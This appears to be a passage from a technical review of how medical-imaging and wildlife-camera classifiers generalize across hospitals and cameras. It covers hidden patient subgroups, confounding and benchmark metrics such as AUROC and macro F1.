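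Slides from the five Dutch centers are one of the three datasets behind that index. Filiot and colleagues, who work for a company that develops such models, computed the index for ten of them, and nine scored lower on the Dutch slides than on either of the other two datasets. Scores on the Dutch slides ranged from 0.01 for a model called Phikon to 0.86 for one called GenBio-PathFM. When they clustered the features of Phikon-v2 by similarity, the clusters matched the centers fairly well (0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) but matched the presence of tumor no better than chance (0.00). Features from the three centers with the same scanner model formed one group, and those from the other two centers each formed their own. For this model, at least, the scanner would have been a better domain label than the hospital.

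Scanners explain only part of the difference between hospitals. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) shows patches with the same biology from different centers side by side, and those from Utrecht are visibly more purple than those from Radboud.

Further training can also reduce the signature. Filiot and colleagues used slides from outside these five centers to train their ten models to ignore differences in acquisition. The index on the Dutch slides rose for all ten. For Phikon-v2, it rose from 0.02 to 0.70, and the model's clusters then matched tumor status (0.67) and no longer matched the center (0.01).

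A model that encodes the hospital may still predict tumors well at a new one, and recent results at new hospitals are much better than earlier ones. Koyun trained a linear classifier on top of each of eight frozen models, using patches from one Camelyon17 hospital, and tested it at each of the other four. Repeating this for every hospital gives 20 ordered pairs, so the results don't depend on a single split. The average AUROC at the new hospital was 0.885 for CLIP, a general model of images and text, and as high as 0.996 for Virchow2. The residual network that Siddique and colleagues trained from scratch on three hospitals had reached 0.74 and 0.77.

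With five test hospitals, the variance between hospitals can be estimated. Averaged over the eight models, AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.008 across test hospitals, and the choice of training hospital mattered just as little. Five hospitals from one small country are still few, and each also served as a training hospital, so the 20 results are not independent. But this variation is much smaller than a difference of 15 points between two hospitals.

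But AUROC depends only on how the patches are ranked, so a hospital signature can change the decisions without changing AUROC. Suppose the stain at a new hospital adds the same amount to the tumor score of every patch. The ranking stays the same, but many patches cross the threshold that separates "tumor" from "normal", and the predicted probabilities are all wrong. Koyun also measured how far those probabilities were from the true frequencies. The standard deviation of this error across test hospitals was 0.043, five times that of AUROC and about twice that of the same error across training hospitals.

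On harder tasks, plain accuracy also falls. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on 14 types of soft tissue tumor. Even the best foundation models lost 6–10% in accuracy on slides stained at other institutions. Adding a few of these slides to the classifier's training data closed much of the gap, as a single slide had done in Camelyon17.

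## Patient groups hidden inside one hospital's X-rays

Every patch in Camelyon17 has a slide number, so researchers can compare the slides within one hospital. X-ray collections also contain subgroups, but often no recorded field separates them. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) named this problem and measured it in three sets of X-rays.

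### Collapsed lungs with and without a chest drain

The most worrying result concerns pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets out the air trapped around the lung and is easy to see on an X-ray. The images come from CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients at one hospital, the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its labels cover 14 conditions but don't record whether a patient has already been treated.

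In a study by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, a radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a network that another researcher had trained on this collection. Many of the pneumothoraces the network missed had no drain. The radiologist then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set and found a drain in 80%. The network's AUROC was 0.87 for pneumothorax overall, 0.94 for the cases with a drain and 0.77 for the cases without. Its positive calls were right 90% of the time for cases with a drain and 60% for cases without.

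These AUROCs are not quite consistent. If both groups had been compared with the same set of other X-rays, the overall AUROC would be the weighted average, $0.8 \times 0.94 + 0.2 \times 0.77 \approx 0.91$, so the three figures must come from somewhat different sets of images. The comparison also does not prove that the network relies on the tube, since the cases without one may be harder to see. But the gap of 0.17 is large, and the network does worse on the patients without a tube, for whom errors matter more.

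An untreated pneumothorax can kill, but a patient with a drain has already been diagnosed and treated, and is at much less risk. If an emergency department used this network to catch new cases, nearly all of them would lack a drain, so the relevant score would be 0.77. The overall score mostly reflects patients who no longer need the software. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues connect this to a rough rule in medicine that serious disease is usually rarer than mild disease, so an average over patients tends to hide failures on the serious cases.

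### Three ways to look for strata

The radiologist's review of mistakes is an example of error auditing. It needs no list of subclasses, and only the groups that look suspicious need new labels. But it works only if the auditor recognizes a pattern, which can be hard for a rare stratum because it produces few mistakes even if the model gets most of its cases wrong.

Experts can instead write a fuller list of subclasses in advance and label the test set with them, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call schema completion. A professional body could agree on such a list so that everyone reports results for the same groups. But the labeling takes a lot of work, the list contains only what its writers thought of, and a new treatment can make it obsolete.

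They tried this on pelvic X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital, using a network that detects hip fractures with an AUROC of 0.994. Its sensitivity, the share of real fractures it detects, was 0.981. After a radiologist sorted the 643 fractures by location and appearance, sensitivity was noticeably lower in two groups, at 0.900 for the 38 subtle fractures and 0.911 for the 81 cervical ones, which run through the neck of the thigh bone. By these figures, the network missed about 12 fractures, about seven of them cervical, though cervical fractures were only 13% of the cases.

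A model can score poorly on a stratum without doing much harm. MURA is a collection of limb X-rays labelled normal or abnormal. A network that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained on it had an AUROC of 0.91 overall, 0.98 on images with metal hardware and 0.76 on images with degenerative joint disease. The labels partly explain the low score, since only 60% of the degenerative cases were labelled abnormal, compared with 92% of the fractures. Radiologists probably leave degenerative changes out of their reports because these findings seldom matter, so a model that misses them does little harm.

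Labels made in advance can also help to separate groups that overlap. For example, *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* reports that in mammography, an imaging finding called architectural distortion was associated with more missed abnormalities even after adjustment for breast density, race and age.

The remaining approach is to let an algorithm propose the groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues took the network's internal features for all test images of one class and ran k-means, a standard clustering method, with two to five clusters. For each number of clusters, they picked the two clusters, each with more than 100 images, whose error rates differed most. They then kept the pair whose centers were furthest apart. This worked well for pneumothorax. Drains appeared in 17% of images in the high-error cluster and 84% in the low-error cluster,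 so someone looking at the two clusters would have had a good chance of noticing the drains.

On MURA, clustering failed to separate the strata. Hardware appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other, and degenerative disease in 12% and 8%, although AUROC differed by 0.22 between these two strata. Clustering saves people from reviewing every mistake, but it finds a stratum only if the features already separate it from the others, and someone still has to work out what each cluster contains.

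The hip, limb and lung results suggest that hidden stratification can occur when a stratum is rare, badly labeled or subtle, or when it lacks a clue that usually accompanies the disease. The longer version of the study, by Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), tested rarity directly on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 20 broad classes of five subclasses each. They trained a network on the broad classes only, and then removed 75% of the dolphins from the training data. Accuracy on dolphins fell by 14 points, from 78% to 64%, but accuracy on marine mammals, the broad class that includes them, fell by only 4, from 69% to 65%.

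Hidden stratification is not inevitable, though. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), including Oakden-Rayner, tested a commercial pneumothorax model and counted an AUROC difference of more than 0.05 as clinically significant. The model's AUROC was 0.981 on simple pneumothorax and 0.997 on tension pneumothorax, the more dangerous form, and it was not significantly worse in any subgroup they examined. This is good evidence for those subgroups, but the model could still perform worse in others.

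### Why a new hospital may show nothing

A benchmark with hospitals as domains would test the pneumothorax network at another hospital, but this may not expose the network's reliance on chest drains, because doctors elsewhere also treat collapsed lungs with them. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) point out in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* that a model which exploits common medical practice "may even generalize well" and still be of little clinical use.

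Suppose the network's AUROC on each stratum is the same at every hospital, measured against the same kind of negative X-rays. At a second hospital where 80% of cases have drains, the overall AUROC is again 0.91, so the benchmark shows no loss from the shift. At a hospital where 90% have drains, it is 0.92, and the network appears to improve. The failure is visible only where a smaller share of cases have drains. In an emergency department where nobody has one yet, the AUROC would be 0.77. Splitting the data by department could therefore reveal more than splitting it by hospital, if someone had recorded the department.

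Methods that train on domain labels have the same problem. Drains are linked to pneumothorax at every hospital, so comparing hospitals gives IRM no evidence that a drain is a bad clue.

### Several causes under one hospital label

A hospital label doesn't identify the cause when a score falls at a new hospital. Zech and colleagues studied pneumonia detection with 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems: the NIH Clinical Center, Mount Sinai in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained the same kind of neural network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both. Each patient from those two systems appeared in only one part of the data split. They used all the Indiana images for testing.

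| Training images | Test: NIH | Test: Mount Sinai | Test: NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Test: Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

(All figures are AUROC.)

The columns for NIH and Mount Sinai allow a rough test-to-test comparison. The Mount Sinai model loses 0.085 when it moves to NIH, but a model trained at NIH reaches only 0.750 there, so the shift itself accounts for about 0.033 and the rest reflects harder test images. In the other direction, the NIH model loses only 0.055, yet it falls 0.107 short of the model trained at Mount Sinai. The smaller drop hides the larger cost. (The comparison is rough because NIH supplied many more training images.)

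The model's AUROC was much higher on the pooled images (0.931) than on either hospital's images alone because pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%). In nearly three quarters of the pairs compared to calculate the pooled AUROC, the image with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the one without comes from NIH. A model can rank these pairs correctly by recognizing the hospital, without using any information about the lungs. Zech and colleagues checked this by ranking images only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, which gave an AUROC of 0.861.

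They then varied the pneumonia rates and kept everything else as equal as they could. Each of five training sets came from 10,000 NIH patients and 10,000 Mount Sinai patients and had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%.

| Pneumonia rate, NIH | Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | AUROC at the two training systems, pooled | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
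| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the model did on familiar hospitals and the worse it tended to do in Indiana. Each Indiana figure is imprecise because only 39 images there show pneumonia. The 95% interval around 0.641, for example, runs from 0.552 to 0.730. The pattern across the five rows is therefore more persuasive than any single row. The pattern also shows that pooling hospitals with different disease rates can hurt performance at a new hospital, even though researchers usually want more training hospitals for domain generalization.

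A network trained to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken was correct for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was the small metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but most individual regions of an NIH image were also enough to identify the hospital.

The label "hospital" also covers differences in the patients' age and sickness, the equipment, and the definition of pneumonia. Mount Sinai's patients were 63 years old on average, compared with 47 at NIH. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays came from portable machines, which hospitals use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of the Indiana patients were outpatients. The software that assigned Mount Sinai's labels from written reports counted a case as positive even when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

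X-rays can also vary by department within one hospital. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department. It correctly classified all 5,805 ward images and all 449 emergency images. The two departments used machines from different makers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colors, with air white instead of black. The researchers noticed this only when they later inspected the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a model could improve its pneumonia predictions by using the department as a clue. If the hospital is the domain label, all of these images have the same label.

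In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) collected 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of them with a fracture. They also collected five facts about each patient, such as age and whether the patient had recently fallen, and 14 about how the hospital handled the case, such as the scanner, the technician and the urgency of the order. They ran the images through a network trained on ordinary photographs and fitted a simple classifier on its features to predict each variable. Every variable was predictable to some degree. AUROC was 1.00 for the scanner model, 0.98 for its maker and 0.79 for whether the order was urgent, compared with 0.78 for the fracture itself.

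The facts about handling predicted fracture better than the image did, with an AUROC of 0.89, and adding the image to them brought no improvement. It was therefore plausible that the image model was inferring fracture only from those same facts. To test this, Badgeley and colleagues kept the 207 test images with fractures and picked about as many without, matching the two groups on progressively more variables.

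| How they chose the images without fractures | AUROC of the image model |
|---|---|
| at random | 0.77 |
| matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| matched on all patient variables | 0.67 |
| matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

Once the groups were matched on all these factors, the model did no better than guessing (95% interval 0.46 to 0.58). Matching on age and sex alone would not have revealed this, which is a problem because those are the fields that most datasets have.

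The result reflects this model more than X-rays in general. The model used images only 299 pixels wide, and its classifier was trained on ten numbers per image and 572 fractures. Badgeley and colleagues ran the same test on the hip fracture network from Adelaide, which was trained on more fractures and used high-resolution close-ups of the joint. Its AUROC was 0.99 with both random and matched controls, though fewer variables were available for matching. Yet this network missed a tenth of the subtle fractures. A model can pass a test for confounding and still fail on a subgroup, so both checks are needed.

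Researchers still pool images from different sources in ways that let the source reveal the diagnosis. *Comparative Evaluation of EfficientNet-B3, Vision Transformers, and RETFound*, a study of seven categories of retinal images, includes an audit of its own data. All the diabetic retinopathy images came from a collection of images 1,024 pixels wide, and all the others came from collections of images 512 pixels wide. A rule based only on width correctly classified 11,221 of 11,223 images as diabetic retinopathy or not.

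### Searching for groups that no field records

Several groups of researchers have developed the clustering idea further since 2019. In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) built it into a training method called GEORGE. They trained a network by ERM, extracted its features, and clustered them within each class, with extra splitting to avoid missing small clusters. They then trained a second network with Group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

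They expected the features to help because the network's decision depends only on them. If two strata had the same distribution of features, the network would have to do equally well on both. A stratum with more mistakes must therefore differ from the others in its features, though not necessarily by much, as the MURA result had already shown.

On CelebA, the dataset of celebrity photographs in which few blond people are men, GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 40.3% to 53.7%, while group DRO with the true groups reached 89.3%. The cluster that best matched blond men contained 88% of them, but only 14% of its members were blond men, so most of the extra weight went to the wrong pictures. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered features from a larger pretrained network, 93% of the best cluster were blond men and worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%. But those features gave worse results than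 the original ones on the other three datasets, and the method includes no way to choose between features.

GEORGE brought no gain on skin lesions. On the hardest benign cases, those where doctors had needed a biopsy, AUROC was 0.875 with ERM, 0.876 with GEORGE, and 0.875 with Group DRO given the true strata. Better clusters could not have helped, since these cases are apparently hard however one weights them.

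The clustering still helped diagnose problems with the model. The ERM model's overall AUROC was 0.957, but nearly half of the benign images showed a colored patch beside the lesion, which made them trivial to classify. In 70% of the runs, the clustering also separated out a group in which at least 77% of the images had needed a biopsy, although the algorithm had no information about biopsies. A clinic that set the model's threshold using its overall performance would get a lower sensitivity than intended on these difficult cases.

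Two papers from 2026 search for hidden groups in a different place from GEORGE. In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) argue that training teaches a network to ignore variation in noise and sharpness, so the network's features may suppress what causes its mistakes. This is compatible with the argument of Sohoni and colleagues, because a difference can remain in the features but be too faint for clustering to detect. Halimi and colleagues therefore cluster the images by their frequency content, without using the network. Fine detail and noise produce high frequencies, and broad shapes produce low ones. They compute each image's Fourier transform and average its strength over all directions at each frequency, which gives a curve of strength against frequency. They then group images whose curves have a similar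 shape, ignoring overall brightness and contrast.

Halimi and colleagues trained networks on X-rays from one hospital's collection, CheXpert, and tested them on three others. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) in the NIH images, AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.86 in every group by age, sex or direction of the X-ray beam, but 0.645 in the worst group by frequency. Grouping by frequency thus exposed a larger gap than grouping by metadata, but the worst group seems to be a leftover category. The study put all clusters with fewer than ten images into one group of outliers, whose AUROC for this task was 0.190 below the overall 0.835, which is also 0.645. Such a group can warn that an image is unusual, but it does not describe one kind of failure. In two of the nine combinations of disease and hospital, the networks did better than average on the outliers.

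CAPRA, the other 2026 method, starts from categories that doctors already use. In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) consider a clinic whose images have no metadata, while a small set of images from elsewhere does. A model learns to guess each field, such as age bracket, sex or image quality, from the image. CAPRA then uses the small labeled set to adjust the model's probabilities, so that guesses given a 70% probability are right closer to 70% of the time. It gives most weight to fields that it can guess reliably and that are associated with large differences in accuracy. It outputs a set of probabilities for each image, which people can use to audit a model or pass on to a training method.

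Li and colleagues combined CAPRA with five training methods on retinal, skin and chest images. Worst-group accuracy rose in 14 of the 15 combinations. For the best method on the retinal images, it rose from 66.9% to 79.0%. The exception was the strongest method without CAPRA on chest X-rays, which retrained only the last layer of a network. Adding CAPRA lowered its worst-group accuracy from 77.7% to 74.5% and its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) from 89.5% to 81.0%. In the retinal data, having metadata for 2% to 5% of the images was enough for most of the benefit.

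Doctors can also understand the groups, because each one has a name. Age was associated with the largest gap in the retinal data, and the lesion's location on the body with the largest gap in the skin data. But the list of fields still has to be made in advance, so CAPRA would have found the failure on untreated pneumothorax only if someone had thought to include chest drains.

### Noise, or groups without a meaning

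If a test set is divided into enough groups, one will score badly by chance. Suppose a model is right on 85% of all cases, there are no hidden strata, and the test set is divided at random into 15 groups of 100. Each group's accuracy has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. The lowest of 15 such values is on average about 1.7 standard errors below the mean, so the worst group would score about 79%. A "failing subgroup" six points below average would then be sampling noise. When Sohoni and colleagues used too many clusters, a version of this problem made the measured worst-case performance unstable and too pessimistic.

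The best way to check that such groups are real is to compare them with random ones. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues shuffled the subclass labels within each broad class of CIFAR-100, and the variance in accuracy between subclasses fell by 66% on average. Halimi and colleagues compared their frequency clusters with random clusters that had the same sizes and proportions of sick patients, over 50 repetitions. AUROC varied more between the real clusters for every number of clusters they tried, in some cases nearly twice as much. In both experiments a substantial part of the variation remained in the random groups, so such controls can show that the strata are real as a set, but not that any particular group with poor performance is real.

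In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) studied a model that detects an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, using a collection of 223,228 images with unusually rich metadata. They formed 15 clusters on validation data, using features from a general image model and the classifier's own predictions, and then assigned the 22,281 test images to these clusters. Measuring accuracy on separate test images meant that a cluster could not score poorly merely because it had been formed around chance errors. After correction for multiple comparisons, accuracy in 11 of the 15 clusters differed significantly from accuracy on the remaining images. The lowest cluster accuracy was 61%, whereas no group defined by metadata fell below 80%.

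The 19-point gap is weaker evidence of hidden strata than its size suggests, because the model called nearly every image in the cluster with 61% accuracy positive. Its sensitivity there was 0.98 and its specificity (the share of healthy cases it cleared) was 0.02. Any clustering that uses a model's predictions can produce such a group, whatever the model, by putting its positive calls together. This was also the only cluster whose AUROC differed significantly from the rest, but a group of images with similar scores will tend to have a low AUROC too. The other clusters are better evidence of strata, though their differences are smaller.

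Bissoto and colleagues also tested the method on known groups. They added two artificial marks to the X-rays, a hospital tag in the corner and bright vertical lines, and made both more common in sick patients. The clustering separated all four combinations of marks without any information about them. This shows that the method can find groups that strongly affect the model, but the effect of real groups may be much weaker.

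A statistically solid group can still have no meaning to a doctor. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), an earlier study of the same X-ray collection, found low-scoring groups that did not line up with sex, age or ethnicity. In the 2026 work, Bissoto and colleagues checked which metadata values were overrepresented in each cluster. The view and direction of the X-ray explained the clusters best, and patient traits explained much less. Some clusters had no explanation. Two clusters with the same description, "support devices, unknown", had sensitivities of 0.39 and 0.15.

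A description can fit many patients in a cluster without defining it. One cluster contained many men with a high body mass index, and its sensitivity was only 0.10. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending such patients to a doctor instead of relying on the model. But when they compared patients by metadata, the sensitivity for morbidly obese patients was 0.47, the same as for everyone. Flagging patients by weight would therefore send many of the wrong people for review, so a clinic would have to flag them by cluster. The clusters also depend on the model that produces the image features. When a medical image model replaced the general one, the gaps were about as large, but several of the groups were now associated with lung disease and none with body mass index.

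The strongest reply is that a person looked at a cluster and found something checkable. Bissoto and colleagues went through the second-worst cluster by hand and kept seeing pacemakers, much as the radiologist in the earlier study had kept noticing missing drains. They retrained the model using Group DRO with that cluster as a group, and balanced accuracy on 200 test images with separate pacemaker labels rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. With so few images, the gain could be chance, but anyone with more labels can test the pacemaker hypothesis. A hospital may reasonably send cases from a cluster that nobody can describe to a specialist, but such a cluster provides no similar hypothesis to test.

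## Camera locations as domains: wildlife photographs in iWildCam

iWildCam, the WILDS dataset of 203,029 wildlife photographs, has 323 cameras as its domains, where Camelyon17 has five hospitals. A classifier has to choose among 182 classes. The most common class is "empty", for pictures without an animal, with about 34% of the data. The ocellated turkey follows with 8% and the great curassow, a large forest bird, with 6%. So many cameras make a fairer test than one unusual hospital. But most of them photograph only a few species, so a method that removes the differences between cameras may also remove differences between animals.

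### Random assignment of cameras

Koh and colleagues assigned the cameras at random, then divided the training cameras' pictures by date, so the in-distribution (ID) test pictures show the same places as the training pictures but on different days.

| Part of the split | Cameras | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 243 | 129,809 |
| ID validation | training cameras, other days | 7,314 |
| ID test | training cameras, other days | 8,154 |
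| OOD validation | 32 | 14,961 |
| OOD test | 48 | 42,791 |

The 48 test cameras were chosen without regard to their appearance, so they are a fair sample of the cameras in this collection. Averaging over them also greatly reduces the effect of any one camera being unusually easy or hard. If accuracy varied between cameras with a standard deviation of 20 points, the mean over 48 equally weighted cameras would have a standard error of $20/\sqrt{48} \approx 2.9$ points, compared with 20 points for a single test camera.

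Koh and colleagues also cite random assignment as their reason for accepting a train-to-train comparison here. In the 2021 baselines, ERM's macro F1 drops from 47.0 to 31.0. They expect this drop to be large enough that a test-to-test comparison would also show one, but they did not run that comparison.

The cameras are very unequal, however. They hold from 1 to 8,494 pictures, with a median of 194 and a mean of 629. According to Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chaos Is a LADDER*, only 35 of the 48 test cameras have at least 50 pictures. Average accuracy counts pictures, so the largest cameras dominate it. If camera $k$ has $n_k$ pictures, the test set is worth about

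$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k n_k\right)^2}{\sum_k n_k^2}$$

cameras of equal size. Suppose one test camera had 8,000 of the 42,791 pictures and the other 47 shared the rest equally. The 48 cameras would then be worth only about 20.

Two randomly chosen sets of cameras can differ a lot. ERM's accuracy was 62.7% on the validation cameras and 71.6% on the test cameras, but its macro F1 was higher on the validation cameras, at 37.4 compared with 31.0. Koh and colleagues attribute part of the accuracy difference to the smaller share of empty pictures at the validation cameras. Macro F1 differs partly because it averages over the classes present in each set, and a rare species may be present in only one of them. The baselines use only one random split of the cameras, and another split would probably have given noticeably different scores.

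### Few species at each camera

Pictures from one camera share a background, vegetation and angle because the camera always points at the same scene. The lighting and the animals that pass by also depend on the location. Beery, Morris and Perona (2019), in *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset*, describe an earlier collection from the American Southwest and Idaho in which each location has a "different and peculiar class distribution".

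If one camera mostly photographs peccaries in front of the same fallen tree, a network can learn to use the tree as a clue for "peccary", which is useless at other cameras. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a paper on recognizing British wildlife, credits Sara Beery, Grant Van Horn and Pietro Perona with showing that tests at the training cameras greatly overstate accuracy at new ones, largely because networks rely on such clues. Koh and colleagues hoped that a method with access to the camera labels would learn to ignore these backgrounds, as people easily do.

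In *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021) counted the distinct classes at each camera. Half of the cameras have fewer than five classes, and about three quarters have ten or fewer. No camera has more than 24 of the 182 classes. At some cameras every picture belongs to the same class, so the class can be predicted from the camera's identity alone.

This is an extreme form of label shift, a change between domains in how common each class is. Irie and colleagues suggest that it could be a problem for training methods that group pictures by domain, but they say further analysis is needed before anyone can attribute those methods' poor results to it.

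### How matching cameras could erase species

When two hospitals have different mixes of cases, CORAL can push a network to discard useful features. In iWildCam, the classes themselves, which the network has to tell apart, appear in different proportions at different camera locations.

To isolate the effect, suppose that every species looks exactly the same at every camera, so that pictures of class $c$ have average features $m_c$ everywhere. If $\pi_{d,c}$ is the share of class $c$ at camera $d$, the average features at that camera are $\mu_d = \sum_c \pi_{d,c}\, m_c$. Two cameras then differ by

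$$\mu_1 - \mu_2 = \sum_c (\pi_{1,c} - \pi_{2,c})\, m_c.$$

Suppose half the pictures at one camera are empty and half show impalas, while at another camera half are empty and half show ocelots. If empty pictures have the same average features at both cameras, the cameras' overall averages differ by $\tfrac{1}{2}(m_{\text{impala}} - m_{\text{ocelot}})$, where $m$ is the average feature vector for each animal. CORAL penalizes this difference, which is zero only if impalas and ocelots have the same average features. The network's linear last layer would then give both animals the same average score for every class. The classification loss favors features that distinguish the animals, so the damage depends on the weight of the CORAL penalty.

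For IRM, the difficulty is that under label shift no single classifier may be optimal at every camera, because the best guess about an unclear picture depends on which animals live nearby. By Bayes' rule, the probability of class $c$ given features $\phi$ is

$$P_d(c \mid \phi) = \frac{\pi_{d,c}\; p(\phi \mid c)}{\sum_k \pi_{d,k}\; p(\phi \mid k)}.$$

Suppose an ocelot is twice as likely as a gray fox to produce a particular blurred picture. At a camera that photographs both species equally often, the probability that the picture shows an ocelot is 67%. At a camera that photographs nine foxes for every ocelot, it is 18%. The best guess is therefore ocelot at the first camera and fox at the second, even though the animals look the same at both. One classifier can be optimal at both cameras only if the features determine the species.

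Small cameras add a statistical problem. The usual way to estimate the squared gradient in IRM's penalty is to compute the gradient separately on two halves of a camera's pictures in the batch and multiply the results. If the halves were independent, this product would be correct on average. But when the program draws pictures without replacement, a picture in one half cannot also be in the other, so the halves tend to err in opposite directions. For a camera with $n$ pictures, an average gradient of $\bar g$ and a variance of $v$ between pictures,

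$$\mathbb{E}[g_1 g_2] = \bar g^{\,2} - \frac{v}{n-1}.$$

The estimate can be negative, and a negative penalty rewards the network for making the gradients vary. The error is $v/9$ for a camera with ten pictures but only $v/193$ for one with 194, the median. Most of the bias would therefore come from the cameras with the fewest pictures, which the sampling procedure selects as often as those with the most. Koh and colleagues suspect that this bias caused IRM's very low macro F1 of 15.1, but they did not test this.

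CORAL's comparisons are noisy too. The baselines used batches of 16 pictures, and at the default of eight pictures per camera, each batch contains two cameras. CORAL therefore estimates the covariance of 2,048 features from only eight pictures per camera. Training lasted 12 passes through the data, or about 97,000 batches. The 243 cameras form 29,403 pairs, so CORAL compares any given pair only about three times.

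These arguments show how the methods could fail, but the scores support some of them more than others. CORAL had a slightly higher macro F1 than ERM on the test cameras (32.8 to 31.0) and a lower one on cameras seen in training (43.5 to 47.0). If matching features erased some information about species, the loss was too small to cancel whatever CORAL gained at new cameras. IRM did badly on both sets of cameras, but either label shift or the biased penalty could produce that result. An experiment that balanced the species across cameras, or dropped the smallest cameras, could distinguish between the two explanations.

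### Night, bursts and empty pictures

WILDS treats each camera as a single fixed distribution, but a camera's pictures vary with the hour and the season. Beery and colleagues note that animals can be blurred at night, hidden by bushes, camouflaged against the background, or so close to the camera that only part of the body is visible. A camera's average accuracy combines results from all these conditions. Timestamps can separate day from night, but the metadata doesn't record whether an animal is behind a bush.

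The species photographed at a camera also change over time. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) follows 546 cameras through successive periods. At each step, it updates a model with the pictures collected so far and tests it on the next period. These updates often fail, partly because some species do not pass the camera during a given period. Accuracy also varies between cameras, even for a new model. Without any training on their pictures, BioCLIP 2, a general model for recognizing organisms, had over 90% accuracy at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at another 162.

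Many pictures contain no animal because wind in the trees, a passing car or a hiker can set off the shutter. Beery and colleagues report that such triggers cause up to 70% of the pictures at a location. The cameras also shoot in bursts. Some ecologists label every picture in a burst with the animal's name, including frames taken after it has left, while others label frame by frame. Beery and colleagues estimate that up to 5% of the labels in their Southwest collection are wrong. Koh and colleagues point out that such errors limit every model's score but should affect familiar and new cameras equally.

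Bursts can distort measured ID performance. The first version of iWildCam in WILDS randomly split pictures from the training cameras between the training set and the ID test set, so frames from one burst could land in both. A network could then do well on the ID test set by memorizing nearly identical training pictures. The current version splits the pictures by date, which keeps each burst together.

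Miller and colleagues compared the two versions in their study of whether ID scores predict OOD scores. With the current version, the fit between the two macro F1 scores had an $R^2$ of 0.88 for 66 networks pretrained on ordinary photographs, and 0.54 for 63 networks trained from scratch. With the old version the relationship was much weaker. The pretrained networks formed a nearly vertical line, with almost the same high ID scores and very different scores at new cameras. The new cameras tested the models in the same way in both versions, so a change in the ID test alone could make a regular relationship look irregular. (The two experiments also differed in image size and in the filtering of doubtful labels, but Miller and colleagues are confident that the split is the main cause.)

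Dividing by date does not remove every near-duplicate, because two empty pictures from the same camera at the same hour on different days may be almost identical. A few days can also be a poor sample of a camera's pictures. The ERM baseline had 82.5% accuracy on the ID validation set and 75.7% on the ID test set, although both sets come from the same cameras and Koh and colleagues assigned the dates at random. This 6.8-point difference is larger than the 4.1-point difference between the ID test set and the new cameras.

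### Accuracy and macro F1 order the methods differently

The ranking of the 2021 baselines depends on the measure. The table gives scores at new cameras, with standard deviations over three seeds in parentheses. "Reweighted" is ordinary training with equal total weight on each class.

| Method | Validation accuracy | Validation macro F1 | Test accuracy | Test macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.7 (2.4) | 37.4 (1.7) | 71.6 (2.5) | 31.0 (1.3) |
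| CORAL | 60.3 (2.8) | 37.0 (1.2) | 73.3 (4.3) | 32.8 (0.1) |
| IRM | 47.2 (9.8) | 20.2 (7.6) | 59.8 (3.7) | 15.1 (4.9) |
| Group DRO | 60.0 (0.7) | 26.3 (0.2) | 72.7 (2.0) | 23.9 (2.1) |
| Reweighted | 57.8 (2.8) | 30.9 (0.3) | 68.8 (1.6) | 26.2 (1.4) |

Group DRO's test accuracy was 1.1 points higher than ERM's, but its macro F1 was 7.1 points lower. The accuracy gain is well within seed noise (the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points), while the drop in macro F1 is about five standard errors. Someone who looked only at accuracy could conclude that Group DRO is as good as ERM or slightly better, and would miss a large drop in performance on the less common species.

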